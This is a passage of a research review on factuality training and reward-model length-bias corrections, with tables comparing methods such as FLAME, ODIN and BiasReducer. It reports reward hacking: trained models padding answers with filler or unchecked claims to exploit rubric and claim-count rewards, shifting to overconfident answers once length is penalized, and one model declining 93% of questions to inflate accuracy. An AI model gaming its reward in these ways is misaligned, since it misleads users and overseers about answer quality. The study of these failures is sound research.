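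Wang and colleagues also tried an AI judge that compared the new answer with the original and rewarded the new one for being more informative, regardless of accuracy. This didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. They suspect the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors.

### Five methods on the same questions

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, including Chen and colleagues' reward and FLAME, which Lin and colleagues proposed after measuring the effects of ordinary training. FLAME trains a model to prefer whichever of its own answers have higher precision. A third method, *FactAlign* (2024), treats an answer as good if its F1@100 is above the model's own average. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, reward correct answers to short questions and give some credit for declining to answer.

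The researchers repeated the original experiments and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and tested all the versions on the same questions. The table shows VeriScore results for 490 biographies. The last column counts only supported claims that an AI judge also considered relevant.

| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision with relevance filter |
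|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

No method improved substantially on the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision because it answered in about three words, which is useless for a biography. When irrelevant claims no longer counted, Chen and colleagues' reward raised F1@20 from 0.325 to 0.342, a small but statistically significant gain.

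Filler claims appeared in about two fifths of the biographies from every model except FAITH. The relevance filter lowered those models' precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual questions. Chen and colleagues' reward, mentioned earlier, rose with the number of filler claims. One model, asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, said that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the S/(1 + T) part of the reward and nothing for relevance, which lowered its total by at most 0.1.

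This is good evidence that filler raises the reward, but weaker evidence that training increased filler. On biographies, the average number of supported but irrelevant claims fell from 1.4 for the untrained model to 1.1 after training with Chen and colleagues' reward. On the general questions, it rose only from 4.0 to 4.4.

The training may have been too short to have much effect. Amatya and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' method for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They compared the methods on only one base model and trained each method once. Their results don't rule out large gains from full training, but nobody has independently reproduced those gains.

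Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. When they agreed with each other, VeriScore's verdict matched theirs 84% of the time. VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so the models' true precision is probably higher than in the table. The relevance filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The drop of 4 to 15 points is therefore an upper bound on the effect of filler, which may be only about half as large.

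The scoring choices mattered more than the training methods. Checking biographies against only the subject's Wikipedia article lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K from 0.44 to 0.33 for the same answers.

Amatya and colleagues' attempts to repeat the original experiments also show why a higher score can be misleading. On a set of 500 short questions, the accuracy of KnowRL's published model rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but only because the score ignored refusals. The model declined 93% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

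FactAlign's published model made almost the same number of claims as the original model, but about three fewer were unsupported. When Amatya and colleagues used the method to train a smaller model, leaving out some of the training data, its answers became shorter but went from 7.7 to 10.0 claims per 100 words. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, which measuring length alone would not have shown.

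### Grading with a checklist

Another way to exclude filler is to list what a good answer to each question should contain. An AI judge checks each answer against this list, usually called a rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of items the answer satisfies. A claim about the World's Fair would earn nothing if the list covered only the tower's expansion.

A checklist can reward an answer for covering more points without checking whether they are true. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues analysed 12,956 items from medical and science checklists in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Items that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that require the judge to verify a fact or that penalize unwanted content carried 8.6%.

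They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these checklists. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Three leading AI models judged the medical answers, preferring the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the checklist but the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The researchers caution that these results don't prove that the imbalance in the checklists caused the decline.

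*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides more direct evidence by editing answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how a checklist reward changed. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point.

| Edit | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

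A model could therefore leave out the most important advice and still earn a higher reward by mentioning one more item. Training on this reward raised Qwen3 4B's score for covering the checklist from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

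Shortening the answers barely helped. Grouping the same checklist items, so that an answer earned credit only if it satisfied every item in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. The paper's full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels that group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The full method raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score, and raised coverage to 35.0.

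Checklists don't always favour longer answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But two groups of AI-written answers, averaging about 230 and 520 characters, had almost identical mean scores of 0.875 and 0.868. The judges seemed to reward answers for covering the required points, which sometimes took more words. Nobody had trained the writers to maximize these scores, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from them.

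*Health-SCORE* (2026) trained a model on checklist rewards, and the model's answers shrank from an average of 683 tokens to 364. The paper warns that a model can write shorter answers and still exploit the checklist.

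## Corrections for length and detail, and what they displace

Checking every claim is slow and expensive. Most proposed corrections instead start from a reward model that already favours long answers and try to remove that preference. This usually costs much less, but it targets length, which isn't the same as the number of claims.

### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest correction charges an answer for its length:

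corrected score = score − α × length

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a length penalty as a baseline, subtracting one point for every 1,000 characters (α = 0.001 per character). With the reward model FsfairX, the penalty raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% on test pairs in which the better answer was shorter, and lowered it only from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs in which the better answer was longer.

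The results were less clear when a second reward model, GRM, was used to choose training examples for Llama 3 8B. The penalty cut the trained model's average answer from 2,193 characters to 1,571. Its raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 47% to 40%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 38% to 44%. Whether the model improved depends on how much of the judge's preference for longer answers was a mistake.

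A length penalty lowers a score as much for 100 words of greetings as for 100 words of explanation. It discourages extra claims only because they usually make an answer longer.

### Fitting the curve

A penalty also assumes that each extra word earns the same undeserved credit. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that scores rose steadily with length for short answers, more slowly for medium ones, and erratically for long ones. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three steps:

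1. Train an ordinary reward model on preference pairs.
2. Train a small second model to predict the first one's scores from length alone.
3. Train the reward model further, so that it still predicts preferences but its scores no longer correlate with the second model's predictions.

In the third step, the reward model minimizes

loss = preference loss + |correlation(r, f(length))|

where r is its score and f(length) is the prediction from length. The two models take turns training, because the curve changes as the reward model does.

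Post-hoc reward calibration, which Zeyu Huang and colleagues published in 2025, needs no retraining. It estimates the typical score for answers of similar length and subtracts it from each answer's score. According to Lamparth and colleagues, it raised accuracy on a standard test by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. But it assumes that real quality doesn't depend on length. When Shinoda and colleagues applied it to FsfairX on another test, accuracy rose from 50% to 80% where the better answer had the less attractive style, and fell from 88% to 60% where it had the more attractive one. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%.

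### Separate scores and separate pairs

ODIN, a 2024 method, gives the reward model two outputs, or heads:

r = r_quality + r_length

The reward model has two heads, one for length and one for quality. Training makes the sum of their scores predict raters' choices, while pushing the length score to correlate with answer length and the quality score not to. Developers then discard the length head and use only the quality score. In the original experiments, the quality score's correlation with length fell to almost zero, and policies trained on it scored higher than ordinary policies at the same answer length.

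Zhao and colleagues compared ODIN with their own method on Anthropic's preference data, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the recorded preference.

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 80.1% | 58.7% |
| ODIN | 70.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.0% | 71.2% | 67.4% |

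ODIN changed little here, while FiMi-RM became almost equally accurate on both kinds of pair. Neither result shows whether the reward models became better at identifying true claims, because the recorded preferences may contain the same mistake the correction is meant to remove.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, changed the training data instead. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers. Some rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding or deleting filler words. Others kept the length but changed the content, by removing details or substituting different information.

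The rewrites that changed only length showed when a reward model was responding to length. The researchers counted a pair as biased if the model preferred a long answer but switched to the rival in more than half of the comparisons that used these rewrites. This happened in 47% of 49,861 pairs. They then trained the reward model on the reversed preferences, along with equal-length pairs in which the original answer always beat the version with degraded content.

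A policy trained with the corrected reward model won 37% of its length-adjusted comparisons, up from 19% with the uncorrected one, and its answers were a little over half as long. The reward model was still weak. On a general test with pairs of answers, its average accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%, about the same as guessing. On a harder test, where guessing gives 25%, its accuracy rose from 36% to 46% on factual questions but fell from 35% to 24% on mathematics.

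Of these corrections, only the equal-length pairs directly change what the reward model learns about content, but they don't necessarily teach it to prefer true claims. If the detailed original always beats the version with details removed, the reward model may learn to prefer more detail even when the details are false. Pairs that compare a checked true claim with a false one would be safer.

### Two answers of the same length

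Consider two more answers to the question of why the Eiffel Tower is taller in summer. Answer C makes five claims in 53 words:

> The tower is made of wrought iron, which expands when it gets warm. In summer, sunshine and warm air heat the metal, making the tower roughly ten to fifteen centimetres taller than it was in midwinter. It shrinks back when the metal cools.

Answer D makes 11 claims, also in 53 words:

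> Iron expands when warm, so the wrought-iron tower grows ten to fifteen centimetres in summer. Iron expands more than aluminium. Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for the 1889 World's Fair, starting in 1887. It weighs 50,000 tonnes, contains 2.5 million rivets and has three visitor levels. Painters recoat it every seven years.

The claims about aluminium and the tower's weight are false. Suppose a reward model gives 0.1 points for every claim, true or not, and a developer subtracts 0.01 points per word. The table also includes answer B, the original answer with 20 claims.

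| | C | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 53 | 53 | about 150 |
| Claims | 5 | 11 | 20 |
| False claims | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| True claims that help to answer | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Score before penalty | 0.50 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Score after penalty | −0.03 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The penalty takes 0.53 points from both C and D, so D still leads C by 0.6 points and, by the Bradley-Terry formula, should beat it 65% of the time. Subtracting a fitted curve also leaves D's lead unchanged, since it adjusts both answers equally. The penalty does stop B from coming first, but D replaces it, with lower precision than B and fewer useful claims than B or C.

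FiMi-RM and ODIN could do a little more, because they change the reward model. Longer answers usually contain more claims, so if a reward model gave credit for every claim, its scores would still correlate with length, and training would discourage that. But the reward model could meet the training objective by rewarding claims per 100 words instead, and D would still win.

An audit by Wang and colleagues (2026), as described by Lamparth and colleagues, suggests that the problem occurs in practice. The Skywork Llama 8B reward model gave higher scores to answers rewritten to include made-up supporting details or an invented quotation from a named official, while a leading AI judge preferred the versions without them. Because the versions were the same length, a length correction can't remove the reward model's preference. The audit doesn't show whether true details would have scored higher.

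Length-controlled leaderboards don't correct for the number of claims either. AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, and Chatbot Arena can estimate how much length contributed to a model's wins and then predict its win rate if the answers had been equally long. If a model leads by 0.85 in log-odds and length accounts for 0.4 of that, its win rate falls from 70% to 61%. Lamparth and colleagues report that this correction greatly reduces the advantage of wordy models but doesn't eliminate it. One model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on whether it was told to write longer or shorter answers.

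### Corrections that edit the reward model

Two methods from 2026 target several features at once. In one, Shinoda and colleagues looked for neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks length, the number of paragraphs, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks or bold text. They then set each of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to its median value.

In their example, one answer correctly explains why leaves change colour in autumn. A longer, better-formatted answer adds the false claim that scientists have discovered a special "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the false answer 0.016 points higher than the correct one before the edit and 0.063 points lower afterwards. The edit fixed this comparison by removing credit for style, so it might not help if the false answer were plain and short.

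This is one of the few corrections with a separate test of truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, models trained with the edited reward models scored between 0.3 points lower and 1.0 point higher than models trained with the unedited ones. These differences are small. This version of the test also measures how much probability a model assigns to true options in a list, so it doesn't check the claims a model makes in its own answers.

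Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the weights that turn the reward model's internal numbers into a score:

new weights = w − λ × [(w · C) / (C · C)] × C

Here, w is the original list of weights, C is a direction associated with a feature such as length or confidence, and λ sets the strength of the edit. Setting λ = 1 removes that direction from the weights completely. BiasReducer has candidate edits for length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For each new dataset, it chooses the edits for the features that seem to affect the scores most.

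Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy on three tests of bias by 8, 18 and 7 points. Liu and colleagues also trained two small models with an edited reward model and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers.

| Model | Reward model | Quality, out of 10 | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Before training | 4.24 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 285 |
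| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 291 |

The edits prevented most or all of the growth in length without lowering judged quality. The judge also found less verbosity and sycophancy. But Liu and colleagues didn't score factual accuracy separately in these comparisons, and an overall quality score could stay the same if the answers became clearer but less accurate. Claim volume also isn't one of the features BiasReducer can edit.

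### What the corrections cost

Sometimes people want a longer answer. Bu and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues summarize, tested ODIN and a method that balances the training data so that longer answers don't win more often. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer.

A policy trained with the balanced data wrote answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred it to an ordinary RLHF policy in 25% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary one in 45%. Bu and colleagues' own method keeps ODIN's length head but lets the prompt determine how much that head counts. A policy trained this way won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%, and its answers were somewhat shorter. The comparison comes from a single training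 run, but it makes sense to let the correction for length depend on the question.

Lamparth and colleagues found a different drawback of length penalties when they trained Llama 3.2 3B with the Skywork Llama 8B reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran the training four times at each setting. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions and open trivia questions. For the trivia, the models also had to state how likely their answers were to be right.

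| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence about where they started, so the penalty seems to have caused the change. The evidence is clear only for the larger penalty, and even there the 95% interval for open-question accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%.

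When a penalty reduces the reward for length, training pushes the model toward other ways to raise its score. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and a model can shorten an answer by leaving out expressions of uncertainty.

That could explain the rise in confidence but is a less convincing explanation for the fall in accuracy, since leaving out a caveat doesn't make an answer wrong. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 of them from lower accuracy. The heavy penalty may also have damaged the model more generally in ways that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Lamparth and colleagues didn't directly test whether the policy was exploiting the reward model's bias toward confidence, and they didn't count claims. A trivia answer is usually a single claim, so the experiment shows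 that a length correction can make individual claims less reliable, but not that it makes a model put more claims in an answer.

Corrections can also fail to remove the length preference that matters in training and selection, which compare answers to the same question. Lamparth and colleagues tested post-hoc calibration on five reward models, with 64 answers to each question. Across all answers, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same question it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The smallest Skywork model went from a weak preference for longer answers (0.09) to a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.23). On maths problems, the calibrated AllenAI reward model picked a correct solution 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%.

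### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

Most tests of a corrected reward model use a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't always show whether the correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature, or went too far. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

The proof compares starting models that write differently but share the same reward model, correction and test set. The test results are therefore identical, but the correction affects each model differently because length correlates with different things in each model's answers.

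For example, suppose a reward model adds up three features: length, claims per 100 words, and accuracy. Each has a standard deviation of 1, and only accuracy matters to the reader. Removing length from the score changes the trained model's average on another feature by

change = −(correlation of length with that feature) / β

The correlation is taken over the starting model's answers, and β is the penalty for drifting from that model. The table applies this formula to four starting models with β = 1, using correlations adapted from the proof.

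| Correlation of length with claim density | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in claim density | Change in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a new habit |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias moved |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the second and third rows, the starting model's long answers are wordy and its short ones are dense. Once length no longer increases the reward, training shifts the model towards dense answers. Whether those answers are also more accurate depends on the model, so a fixed set of other answers can't be used to find out.

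The definition of a moved bias covers any change in another irrelevant feature, even a decrease, when quality doesn't improve. In the original proof, the other feature decreases. The mathematical result is still correct, but "moved" can suggest a new bias where there isn't one.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias cleanly:

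| Evidence | Number of corrections |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other relevant features weren't adequately measured | 12 |
| Effect on the trained model's quality not measured or not isolated | 13 |

Two of the five failures, post-hoc calibration and Fein and colleagues' method of removing a verbosity direction, come from the review's own re-tests. Fein and colleagues' method improved results on general questions for four reward models and worsened them for one. The review doesn't show that the other 25 corrections failed. Its standard is demanding, since a researcher can always think of another feature to measure. Still, none of the 30 measured confidence in the trained model's answers, an obvious thing to check when a correction discourages long, cautious ones.

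### Measuring the trained model's answers

Lamparth and colleagues propose using the corrected reward model and examining the answers that result. Developers can train a model with it for a short time, or generate many answers and keep the one it scores highest. They should do this with at least two starting models and compare the results before and after the correction. At a minimum, they should report length, confidence and sycophancy alongside quality. They should also report the spread of the reward scores, because shrinking all the scores has the same effect as raising beta. If quality falls, trying weaker corrections can show whether the original was merely too strong.

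Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to classify the outcome, but the proof follows almost directly from their definitions. Measuring true quality is still the hard part, and for factual answers it requires checking the claims.

Claim volume would fit easily into this procedure. For each answer, a developer could record the number of claims, the number of true ones, and how many of those help to answer the question. Together with the word count, these give precision and claims per 100 words. An invented example shows why the word count alone isn't enough:

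| Average per answer | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 200 | 150 |
| Claims | 20 | 20 |
| Claims per 100 words | 10 | 13.3 |
| True claims | 18 | 16 |
| True claims that help to answer | 10 | 7 |
| Precision | 90% | 80% |

This correction made the answers 25% shorter, so it succeeded if judged only by length, but the answers now contain twice as many false claims and fewer useful ones. If the number of claims had instead fallen to 12, with 11 true and 10 of those useful, the correction would have removed mostly filler and errors.

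Automatic claim checkers make mistakes, so people should check a sample of the claims from before and after the correction without knowing which is which. Otherwise, a change in writing style that affects the checker's error rate could look like a change in accuracy. The developer should also test questions that need long answers, where a correction is most likely to remove useful claims along with the filler.
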